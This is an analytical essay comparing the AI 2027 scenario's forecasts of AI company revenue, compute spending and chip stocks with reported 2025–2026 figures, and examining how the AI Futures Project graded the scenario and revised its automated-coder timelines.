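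Net losses are a poor guide to spending at either company, because they include changes in the accounting value of notes and investors' rights. When the company becomes more valuable, these rise in value too, and the increase is recorded as a loss. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, including $94.3 billion from such a charge. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, attributes $34 billion of Anthropic's $42 billion loss in 2025 to the same kind of item, leaving about $8 billion. Sources disagree on OpenAI's net loss for 2025. FutureSearch gives $38.5 billion and Cape Fear Advisors gives $60.4 billion. FutureSearch also mentions a charge of $41.6 billion on top of the operating loss, and the two add up to $62.5 billion, which is closer to the Cape Fear Advisors figure.

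Cash is a better guide to how long a company can keep buying chips. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 65% of its revenue, not far from the 57% it had told investors to expect for the year. Anthropic had forecast that it would burn about a third of its revenue in 2026, but its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half, and its own capital spending was only $482 million. Mowshowitz points out that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still held $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money.

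### Commitments for later years

Both companies have also promised to buy far more computing power than they use now. These commitments are spread over many years and some can be cancelled, but headlines often compare the totals with a single year's revenue, which makes them look unpayable.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against comparing the totals that appeared for Anthropic in the autumn. Reuters reported $518 billion from a confidential draft, about 80% of it payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. A month later, Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gave a higher total. Tully counted $630 billion across seven contracts, and MarketWatch's $807 billion included spending that might never happen. Anthropic then gave its own figure, $895.4 billion, in the amended filing. Some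 of the increase comes from new contracts, but the totals also differ in which deals they include and whether they use minimum or maximum amounts.

Anthropic should pay about half of the $895.4 billion, $447.5 billion, before the end of 2030. This averages about $105 billion a year, close to what OpenBrain spends in 2027, though Anthropic pays less in the first year, around $70 billion. The largest item is about $161 billion in rent to Broadcom for Google-designed chips, and Google, Amazon and SpaceX's AI unit each account for $110 billion or more. The SpaceX contract costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, but after March 2027 Anthropic can leave it on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic stays, the contract would cost about $37 billion a year, more than its whole compute bill for 2026.

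Dean also expected the leading company to start building its own datacenters in late 2026 and to spend about $90 billion on them. Anthropic has begun to move in that direction at about the predicted time. Tully describes a "hybrid" approach in which Anthropic sometimes buys the chips for dedicated datacenters that other companies operate. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a datacenter's cost, so this would raise Anthropic's capital spending from almost nothing to a great deal.

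By November 2025, OpenAI had made $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years. Its later projections of spending through 2030 were smaller, but have risen from about $600 billion to $750 billion and then $856 billion. If the latest total covers 2026 to 2030 and starts from $50 billion in 2026, spending would have to grow about 1.65-fold a year, to roughly $82 billion in 2027.

OpenAI's planned spending for 2027 is below OpenBrain's $100 billion, as is Anthropic's $70 billion for the year to September. OpenAI's planned spending would then go from three months ahead of the scenario in 2026 to a few months behind it in 2027. Anthropic's contracts are closer to a minimum, though, because the company expects to keep buying more short-term capacity on top of them, and OpenAI has already raised its projection twice.

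## Worldwide spending on AI datacenters

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so the companies that own the datacenters pay for most of the chips and buildings. In Dean's forecast, this spending grows about 1.5-fold a year worldwide. OpenBrain's compute bill grows much faster because OpenBrain uses a rising share of the world's chips.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
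| Chips made in the year (H100e) | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Chips available at year's end (H100e) | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |
| Hardware cost per H100e | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Chips made × hardware cost (calculated) | $100B | $200B | $275B | $500B | $900B |
| Total AI datacenter spending | $110B | $270B | $400B | $600B | $1T |

The product in the fourth row is lower than the total every year because Dean's cost per H100e includes servers and networking, while the total also includes cooling, power supply and the rest of the datacenter.

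The gap between them, which covers housing and powering the chips, is $125 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in both 2026 and 2027. Yet the power that the world's AI datacenters need rises by 6 gigawatts in 2025, 14 in 2026 and 33 in 2027. The cost of housing and powering each new gigawatt would drop from about $21 billion to $7 billion and then to $3 billion, and nothing in the forecast explains why. At $7 billion per gigawatt, the total for 2027 would be over $1.1 trillion, so $1 trillion is probably a little low for the number of chips Dean expected.

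The dashboard in *AI 2027* shows "$1T" of global AI capex (capital expenditure) for 2026, while Dean's table has $600 billion. Like the dashboard's $200 billion for OpenBrain, the $1 trillion is the cost of all the compute in use, not one year's spending. This fits Dean's table, where the hardware for 2023 to 2026 adds up to $1.08 trillion. The distinction matters more now than it did in 2025, because some estimates put actual AI spending for 2026 alone at around $1 trillion. The forecast to compare with those estimates is $600 billion, and using the dashboard's figure instead would wrongly make the forecast look exactly right.

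### The budgets for 2025

Dean also looked at the budgets that the four biggest hyperscalers (owners of very large datacenters) had announced by early 2025. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had budgeted $320 billion between them. Dean used data from the research firm Omdia to find the share of each company's 2024 spending that went to AI servers, and assumed that the share would rise.

| | 2025 budget | Share to AI servers, 2024 | Share assumed for 2025 | AI servers, 2025 |
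|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80B | 55% | 70% | $56B |
| Alphabet (Google) | $75B | 42% | 58% | $44B |
| Amazon | $100B | 33% | 48% | $48B |
| Meta | $65B | 50% | 54% | $35B |
| Total | $320B | 44% | 57% | $183B |

The assumed shares may be slightly too high. *Webscale Market Tracker, 2Q25*, a market report on the big internet companies, put all technology at a record 60% of their capital spending in the second quarter of 2025. If AI servers took 57%, only 3% of capital spending was left for ordinary servers and network equipment.

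Dean used these budgets to estimate who would own the chips, but he estimated the world total from chip production, and the two estimates don't fit together well. He has the four companies gaining 8.4 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and Elon Musk's xAI another 1.3 million, out of 11 million made. That leaves 1.3 million for Oracle, CoreWeave, China and everyone else, who had bought about 1.75 million the year before. Either the five companies would buy fewer chips than he estimated or the world would make more.

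Budgets rose during the year. By autumn, according to CNBC figures in Reporter.gr's *Κύμα δαπανών χωρίς προηγούμενο* (2025), Amazon planned to spend $125 billion, Alphabet $91 billion to $93 billion and Meta $70 billion to $72 billion. Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026) gives a Wall Street Journal tally of $410 billion for the four companies' actual spending in 2025, 28% more than the budgets Dean started from. Subtracting the other three companies' plans leaves roughly $120 billion for Microsoft, about 50% more than its $80 billion budget, though the two figures may cover different months because Microsoft's financial year ends in June.

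Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* gives a higher total of nearly $500 billion for the same four companies plus Oracle. Epoch AI used the companies' financial filings because each company defines the capex its executives quote on earnings calls differently. It counted cash spending plus new finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. The difference from $410 billion therefore comes from both Oracle and the leases.

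### Plans for 2026

After first-quarter results, the four companies planned to spend as much as $725 billion in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). That figure uses the top of each company's range. The Wall Street Journal's total at the same time was "more than $670 billion".

Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans again in July. *Over $700 Billion for 2026* puts the total after that at $720 billion to $745 billion, and warns that it adds up unlike things, since Amazon quotes cash spending while Microsoft and Meta include leases. In November, LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) listed about $220 billion for Amazon, $200 billion for Alphabet, $175 billion for Microsoft and $150 billion for Meta, which comes to $745 billion. (Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026) has $190 billion for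 Microsoft, but the July total fits the lower figure better.)

If the four companies spend $745 billion, their capex will have grown by about 80% in a year. Epoch AI's trend of 70% annual growth implied $770 billion for its five companies in 2026, somewhat more than company statements and analysts suggested at the time. Analysts' forecasts have since exceeded the trend, with a consensus of $794 billion for the American hyperscalers.

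The third-quarter results leave some doubt about whether the companies can spend money this fast. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the quarter, more than double the figure of a year earlier (IBTimes UK, *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*, 2026), and kept its plan of $195 billion to $205 billion for the year (TheWrap, *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*, 2026). To meet that plan, it would have to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026), which is 23% to 42% more than in the third. Its spending rose by about 14% from the second quarter to the third. If it rose by the same percentage again, Alphabet would spend about $191 billion for the year, roughly $4 billion less than the low end of its plan, which would hardly change the total for all companies.

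### From capex to AI spending

Hyperscaler capex is the wrong measure for Dean's forecast. It overstates AI spending by including things like Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud servers, which have little to do with AI, but also understates it by leaving out many buyers of AI chips. xAI alone had announced about $30 billion of spending on AI servers for 2025, and *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection of about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance in 2026.

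A rough estimate can correct for both:

AI spending worldwide = (hyperscaler capex − non-AI capex) ÷ hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute

For capex, the estimate uses $490 billion for 2025, based on Epoch AI's "nearly half a trillion", and the analyst consensus of $794 billion for 2026. The consensus probably includes Oracle, since it is about $50 billion more than the other four companies' combined plans.

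The figure for non-AI spending is a guess. If capex has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was about $120 billion a year then. Some of that was already for AI, but non-AI business has grown since, so the table includes estimates of $120 billion, $150 billion and $200 billion.

Epoch AI found that the five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The low estimate assumes that they account for 75% of spending, as they might if the trend continues.

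| Estimate | Non-AI capex | Hyperscalers' share | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $200B | 75% | $390B | $790B |
| Middle | $150B | 71% | $480B | $910B |
| High | $120B | 63% | $590B | $1,070B |
| Scenario (Dean) | | | $400B | $600B |

The formula assumes that every buyer pays the same for a unit of computing power, but prices vary. By Dean's figures, Google paid about $22,000 per H100e in 2024 because it designs its own chips, while the other big buyers paid $36,000 to $39,000. Companies outside the top five mostly don't design their own chips, so the estimate is probably a bit low for them. Leases push the estimate up, because the same servers can appear in the accounts of both the company that built a datacenter and the hyperscaler that leases it.

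Goldman Sachs has made a more detailed estimate for 2026, reported in Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs pegs global AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026* (2026). It counts hyperscaler spending above the 2022 level as AI spending, adds private firms and companies outside the US, leaves out leases where it can, and arrives at $1.019 trillion. About $257 billion of this comes from firms other than the public hyperscalers, close to the middle estimate's $263 billion. The two estimates differ on the public hyperscalers' spending, of which Goldman attributes $762 billion to AI. That is only 4% less than the full consensus, which seems a small deduction for everything else they build. The middle estimate may therefore be closer, though Goldman has better data.

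The research firm IDC gives a much lower figure for 2025, $318 billion of AI infrastructure investment, according to a New York Times article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. If IDC counts only computing hardware, its figure should be compared with Dean's hardware total of $275 billion rather than his $400 billion. Dean thought that chips made up around 80% of infrastructure spending in 2024, and at that ratio IDC's figure would imply about $400 billion in total.

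The scenario's figure was about right or somewhat low for 2025 and clearly too low for 2026. Spending in 2026 exceeds it by about a third even on the low estimate, and by half on the middle one. Dean's path reaches the low estimate over six months late and $910 billion a year about ten months late.

### Counting chips

Spending can also rise because chips, memory or buildings cost more, so the number of chips is a useful check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips from company reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage, and converts each type to H100-equivalents by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Dean's measure also accounts for how many bits each operation handles, but Epoch AI says the choice of measure usually makes little difference.

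Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Dean based his estimate of 18 million on chips produced, so the number sold is the better comparison.

The world's stock tripled in 2025 by Epoch AI's count, so it began the year at just under 7 million. Dean's starting estimate of 8.5 million was too high, and the growth he expected, 2.25-fold a year, was too low. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

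Growth has slowed since. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity rose 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, which would take it from about 12 million H100e to 31 million. For the rest of 2026, the table's lower assumption is that quarterly sales stay flat after the second quarter, and its higher assumption is that they keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Juniewicz and You measured in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

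| World stock of AI chips (H100e) | Scenario | Epoch AI's counts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 8.5M | just under 7M |
| End of 2025 | 18M | about 20M |
| Mid-2026 | about 27M | about 31M |
| End of 2026 | 40M | 44M–49M (projected) |

(The scenario's mid-2026 figure assumes steady growth over the year.)

Chip sales look unlikely to stay flat. Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, accounted for just under 1 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Epoch AI (2026) reports that their supplier, Broadcom, shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

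Most of Epoch AI's estimates for particular chips have a 90% range whose top is about twice its bottom. A difference between 18 million and 20 million could therefore easily be estimation error, and even the projected lead at the end of 2026 equals only one to three months of the scenario's growth. It is safer to describe the world's chip stock as roughly on the scenario's path than as ahead of it, although spending is well ahead.

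### Where the extra money went

In 2025, the middle estimate of $480 billion bought about 13 million H100e, or $36,000 each including buildings and power. Dean's table gives the same cost per H100e, with $400 billion buying 11 million. For 2026, Dean expected 25 million H100e at $24,000 each, but if sales keep growing, $910 billion buys about 29 million at $31,000 each. On these figures, only about a third of the 2026 spending above Dean's forecast would go to extra chips, and the rest to the higher cost per H100e. Even the low spending estimate gives $27,000 per H100e.

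The price of memory chips is one likely cause. Mint reports that it has "skyrocketed" because of a shortage, and that fiber-optic cable and electric power are also scarce. Meta raised its 2026 budget partly because components cost more. Dean was right that memory would be a bottleneck, but he didn't expect scarce chips to affect prices until 2027.

The AI chips themselves don't seem to have become worse value. Heffernan cites another Epoch AI finding in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, that each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance every year since 2023. At that rate, the cost of a given amount of computing power falls by a third each year, the same fall as in Dean's table for total cost in 2026. An average over three years could hide a smaller improvement in 2026, but it suggests looking at the costs of servers, networks and buildings, which Epoch AI's chip prices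 leave out.

Timing probably also explains part of the gap. Companies pay for land, buildings and power equipment before they install chips, so when construction is speeding up, a year's spending includes a lot for facilities whose chips will arrive the following year. Dean's method doesn't account for this because it multiplies each year's chips by their cost in the same year. Some of the higher 2026 costs could therefore be early spending on 2027 capacity.

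Buyers may also have gained capacity for running AI agents that H100-equivalents don't measure. Li found that this capacity grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agents work with long stretches of text, so a chip's memory and its connections to other chips matter as much as its arithmetic. In Epoch AI's model, described in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can do eight times as much of this work as the older H200. When Epoch AI tested the GB300 on the AI model Kimi K3, the chip reached only about half of the calculated speed. Still, some of the higher cost per H100e is surely the price of better memory, which companies that sell agents would have good reason to pay for.

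### 2027

CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that Alphabet's finance chief said in October that its capital spending would increase significantly in 2027. The company hasn't given a figure. LaC News24 cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion for the hyperscalers' combined spending. Applying the same formula to that upper figure gives $1.28 trillion of AI spending worldwide on the low assumptions and $1.43 trillion on the middle ones, both above the scenario's $1 trillion. The hyperscalers would need to raise their spending by only about 8% for the middle estimate to reach $1 trillion.

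Spending on datacenters is getting harder to finance. Alphabet's capex exceeded the cash from its operations for the second quarter in a row, and it raised $41 billion by selling bonds and shares. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Bank of America estimates that in 2027 the hyperscalers will spend about $163 billion more than they take in. Alphabet's shares fell 12% after it reported its results, and pressure from lenders and shareholders could make the companies slow down.

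The scenario's target of 100 million H100e by the end of 2027 is harder to reach than its $1 trillion in spending. To get there from 49 million, chipmakers would have to sell 51 million in a year, 1.8 times as many as in 2026. Sales have recently grown faster than that. But at 2026's cost of $31,000 each, 51 million would cost about $1.6 trillion, which is more than the middle estimate gives even with Bank of America's highest figure. The cost of each H100e would have to fall by about a tenth to fit that estimate, but Samsung, a major memory maker, expects the memory shortage to get worse in 2027.

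## How the authors scored the scenario against events

By late 2026 the leading AI company's revenue was months ahead of the scenario, its valuation was a few weeks behind, and the world's stock of AI chips was roughly on schedule. The AI Futures Project combines gaps like these into a score that it calls the pace of progress. A score of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For any one measure,

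pace of progress = time the scenario took to reach a value ÷ time reality took to reach it

Both times are measured from the publication of AI 2027. The AI Futures Project dates this to 2025.25, the beginning of April 2025, in a footnote to its August 2026 grading.

Valuation is the simplest example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at the start. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI took about six months, reaching it in October. Dividing two by six gives a score of 33%. The authors' score was 44%, and the difference probably comes from where in the month they placed each date. With both dates at the end of the month, the times are three and seven months, and the score is 43%.

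OpenAI ended 2025 with a revenue run rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. At the scenario's growth rate, OpenBrain would need about five more weeks to make up the difference. It would therefore reach $20 billion in a little over ten months, compared with nine for OpenAI, which gives a revenue score of about 113%. Lifland's comments at Second Thoughts support this. He said that revenue and valuation averaged 80%, so if valuation scored 44%, revenue must have scored about 116%.

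Scores over short periods are volatile. A one-month difference in the scenario's timing changes the score by 11 percentage points after nine months, but by only about 5 after 21 months, at the end of 2026.

With the later figures, the formula gives Anthropic's revenue a score of 1.3 to 1.4, depending on whether its cloud partners' fees count as revenue. Its valuation on 3 December 2026 scores about 0.9.

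### The February 2026 grading

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded 15 quantitative predictions from the scenario and found that overall progress in 2025 had been roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The cutoff was the end of 2025, so models released in 2026 didn't count.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (run rate) | $18B at the end of 2025 | about $20B | about 1.16 (calculated) |
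| Valuation | $500B in June 2025 | $500B in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Compute | Several series | Mostly on pace | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| Coding time horizon | Central path of the authors' model | Slightly ahead | 1.04 |
| AI software R&D uplift | 1.9x by the end of 2026 | Well below the path at the end of 2025 | 0.17 |

SWE-bench Verified is a test made of real programming problems from GitHub. The authors expected the best score to rise from 72% when the scenario came out to 85% by the middle of the year. It reached 74.5% by then and only 81% by the end of the year. The test has since lost credibility. OpenAI found faulty problems in it and signs that models had seen solutions during training, as a reader noted in a comment to the AI Futures Project.

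A coding time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that an AI can complete with a given reliability, here 80%. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes the measurements. The score of 1.04 compares them with a central path from the authors' April 2025 model and means that progress was roughly on schedule. The graph that the authors originally published contained an error and showed a faster path. Against that graph the score is 0.66, which means that progress was about a third slower than predicted.

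The largest training run was the possible exception in compute. The authors' best guess was that no leading company had yet trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They were very unsure, because companies rarely disclose such figures.

If all 15 predictions count equally, the mean score is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors instead worked out a typical score for each category and combined those scores, which gives 58% to 66%. They explained that seven of the predictions were about compute, which is less central to tracking AI progress than that share suggests. Most of their uncertainty is about how capable a model a given amount of compute will produce, and they can track capability directly.

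The reason is sensible, and the choice made their own forecast look worse. But the same 15 results can support a headline score anywhere from 58% to 84%, a wider range than any later revision of the score has covered.

### Why uplift scored 17%

AI software R&D uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's progress on its algorithms. It is usually much lower than coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, because faster programmers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. In a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median answer was a coding uplift of 2, and the AI Futures Project thinks this implies a much smaller gain for research as a whole.

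The score is low mainly because the authors lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025 after METR published a randomized trial. In that trial, experienced open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The authors' estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as their original estimate for the beginning of the year.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the score. Suppose the authors thought uplift was 1.30 in April 2025 and expected 1.60 by the end of December, but later decide that it went from 1.05 to 1.35. The gain is 0.30 either way, but uplift reaches 1.35 after a month and a half in the scenario and after nine months in reality, so the score is 17%. If both keep rising at the same rate, the score climbs to about 55% by mid-August 2026, even though progress has not sped up.

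A low score can therefore mean that growth was slower than expected or that the forecast's starting value was wrong. A wrong starting value is unlikely for revenue, because the authors had OpenAI's reported figures to start from.

### The revisions of July and August

The authors raised their overall estimate to about 75% in July 2026. On 16 August, the AI Futures Project published a new grading in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). It put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging, and Kokotajlo used 75% as his own figure.

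The list of predictions had changed too. The authors dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions because they were old. They left out the compute budget of DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese company, because they had too little data on its real counterpart. AI 2027 gives separate figures for the uplift from publicly available models and from the models that companies use internally. In February the authors had compared both figures with a single estimate, but in August they made a separate estimate for each.

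Some of the rise in the score therefore comes from dropping predictions rather than from faster progress. SWE-bench Verified had been one of the weakest results, so leaving it out raised the average. Dropping compute predictions that were mostly on pace probably lowered it, but by less.

Revenue and valuation could explain much of the rest. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's run rate of $65 billion scored about 1.4, and its May valuation of $965 billion scored just under 0.9. The two scores average about 1.15, up from 0.80 in February. If revenue and valuation together form one of four or five equally weighted categories in the headline figure, that increase adds 7 to 9 percentage points. It would account for most of the rise from 65% to 75%, or about half of the rise to 80%, the middle of the August range.

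The biggest forecasting error in the August grading was about public opinion. The authors had expected far more people to name AI as an important issue, but the survey they chose showed no increase. They suspect the survey was a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year earlier.

They also graded the story's events, but not numerically. They judged the section on coding automation in early 2026 to be very accurate. They rated the mid-2026 section much lower because they saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects or prioritized acquiring compute for them. They also think OpenAI and Anthropic have weaker security than OpenBrain has by that point in the story.

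### Newman's objection

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, argued in spring 2026 that the 65% headline figure mostly reflected things other than what AI can do in the real world, such as benchmark scores and datacenter construction. He thought uplift was the most important part of the forecast, and it had scored only 17%. He suspected that the 80% score for revenue was too low.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both replied in the comments that the 17% came from the revised starting point. Lifland also wrote that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which must be a slip, because that would be a score of 83%. He pointed out that the 80% was an average of revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, and valuation, which was far behind. Kokotajlo added that revenue is "pretty directly related to real-world AI capabilities", so it shouldn't count among the measures Newman distrusted.

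Newman corrected his post but kept part of his argument. OpenAI and Anthropic then had a combined revenue run rate of around $60 billion, which he called extremely high for such a young technology but extremely low for AI as powerful as the benchmark scores imply. He thought the low revenue suggested that businesses struggle to put AI to use and that models have weaknesses the benchmarks miss.

Newman was right that few of the graded measures describe useful work. Only uplift and revenue do, since compute is an input, a benchmark is a test, and a valuation is mostly a bet on the future. But the authors had already reduced the weight of compute. If uplift was one of four or five equal categories, it lowered the headline figure by 11 to 15 points, so the average hardly hid it. Newman also took the 17% as the amount of uplift, but it was a ratio of two lengths of time.

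Lifland's correction was also right, and it is a good reason to look at each score separately. The 80% average makes both business forecasts look a little too high, but one was too low and the other was much too high.

Kokotajlo's claim about revenue is harder to accept in full. Revenue is good evidence that models are useful, because customers don't pay tens of billions of dollars for models they can't use. But it isn't a close measure of capability, as the gap between revenue and capability in 2025 showed. It is even weaker evidence of whether AI can speed up AI research, which the scenario's events in 2027 depend on. Newman's answer is more an argument against trusting benchmarks than against the revenue forecast, which wasn't too high.

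Newer evidence on research speed is mixed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They wrote in November that, if METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. That would be about 1.25 times the scenario's pace, on a measure close to the one Newman cared about most. But the estimate is very rough, and METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

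The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reached a conclusion much closer to Newman's. He used data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI, and found that it completes far shorter tasks at work than the benchmarks suggest. The length of task that AI could handle with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario predicts. Both findings could be true, since AI might speed up a laboratory by doing many short tasks even if it can't finish long ones.

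Newman also doubted that any grading could settle much before 2027. He thought people who expect explosive progress and people who expect a slower, more complicated path would make similar predictions until AI reaches roughly human-level generality. Lifland objected that this would leave nothing to learn from in the meantime. He expected useful evidence to appear earlier, though it would need careful interpretation. Newman agreed he had overstated the point and changed his text to say that the two views do not diverge "much".

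### How other forecasters did

The AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most were fairly new to the field. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was closer to the AI 2027 authors' outlook than most people are. Epoch AI published the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

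| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16B | $30.4B |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human reference solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
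| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most benchmarks but underestimated revenue by nearly half. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December the combined run rate was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion.

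Most of the remaining $8 billion or so was due to Anthropic. OpenAI's run rate grew about 3.6-fold in 2025, close to what the median forecast implied, but Anthropic's grew about tenfold. AI 2027, written a few months later, predicted only a tripling for its leading company. Its forecast came closer because it started from a newer figure and covered only one company, which in 2025 was OpenAI, so it didn't depend on Anthropic's growth.

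Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, reviewed her own answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had predicted combined revenue of about $17 billion and had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI announced a jump from about 2% to 24% a week after she registered her forecast. She noted that her errors were the reverse of the pattern people usually expect, which is to underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

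Cotra first wondered whether she had misread the revenue question, because $17 billion was close to the companies' revenue for all of 2025. She then realised that she had probably just multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate. The same growth rate applied to the higher starting figure would have given about $24 billion, which is still too low, but by a fifth instead of almost half.

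She raised her forecast for December 2026 to $110 billion and gave a one-in-five chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic had passed a combined $110 billion by September, without counting xAI. Anthropic's share includes its partners' fees.

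## How revenue entered the authors' timeline forecasts

AI 2027's authors have revised their forecasts several times since publishing it. In one revision, in August 2026, they used revenue to help estimate when the leading AI company would have an Automated Coder (AC). They define this as an AI so good that the company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

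| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Part played by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | None |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Supporting evidence |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | One of three anchors |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | None |

The November milestone is more demanding. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

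### December 2025: later dates, set by time horizons

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the models behind AI 2027 and forecast full coding automation about three to five years later than they had. Much of the change came from the authors' lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

The new model measures progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI system with the efficiency of the training methods. Doubling the efficiency counts the same as doubling the computing power. To forecast when the AC would arrive, the authors chose the coding time horizon they thought it would need, then used METR's measurements to estimate how much effective compute would produce that horizon.

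They later said this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what length of task an AI must be able to complete before a company would give up its engineers, and perhaps no finite length is enough. Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the trend. Ten doublings of the time horizon take 40 months if each takes four months, but only 26 if the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. In the second case, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

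METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) showed that changing one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters, the one that controls whether doublings get faster, could move the model's forecast for the AC from 2028 to 2049. Because the value of that parameter is disputed, the forecast needs other evidence.

The authors still treated revenue as something to predict. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited readers to forecast that year's AI revenues, along with benchmark scores, uplift and public opinion.

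### April 2026: revenue as a supporting sign

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their AC medians about a year and a half earlier. Coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than the two forecasters had expected, and both still considered METR's time horizon trend the best single piece of evidence.

The authors cited Claude Code's sales and Anthropic's total revenue, which was still growing tenfold a year, as signs that the improvement was real. These figures probably made them more confident in the time horizon trend, but their forecasting model didn't use any revenue data.

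A reader asked what the two leading companies would be earning by the end of 2026. The authors replied that extending the trends gave $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI. They found this hard to believe because Anthropic had less computing power and would have to take chips away from research or earn much higher margins. By October the run rates were about $81 billion and $50 billion, and Anthropic's margins had risen a lot. So far, revenue has followed the trends more closely than the authors expected.

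In another reply, one of the authors suggested that revenue might also help estimate when the AC will arrive, for instance if AI coding looked likely to bring in more than all software engineers earn combined.

### August 2026: the revenue anchor

In August, Lifland and colleagues added two ways of estimating when the AC will arrive, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift. Brendan Halstead, who had helped build the December model, gave his own forecast for the first time, with a median of January 2029. All three forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

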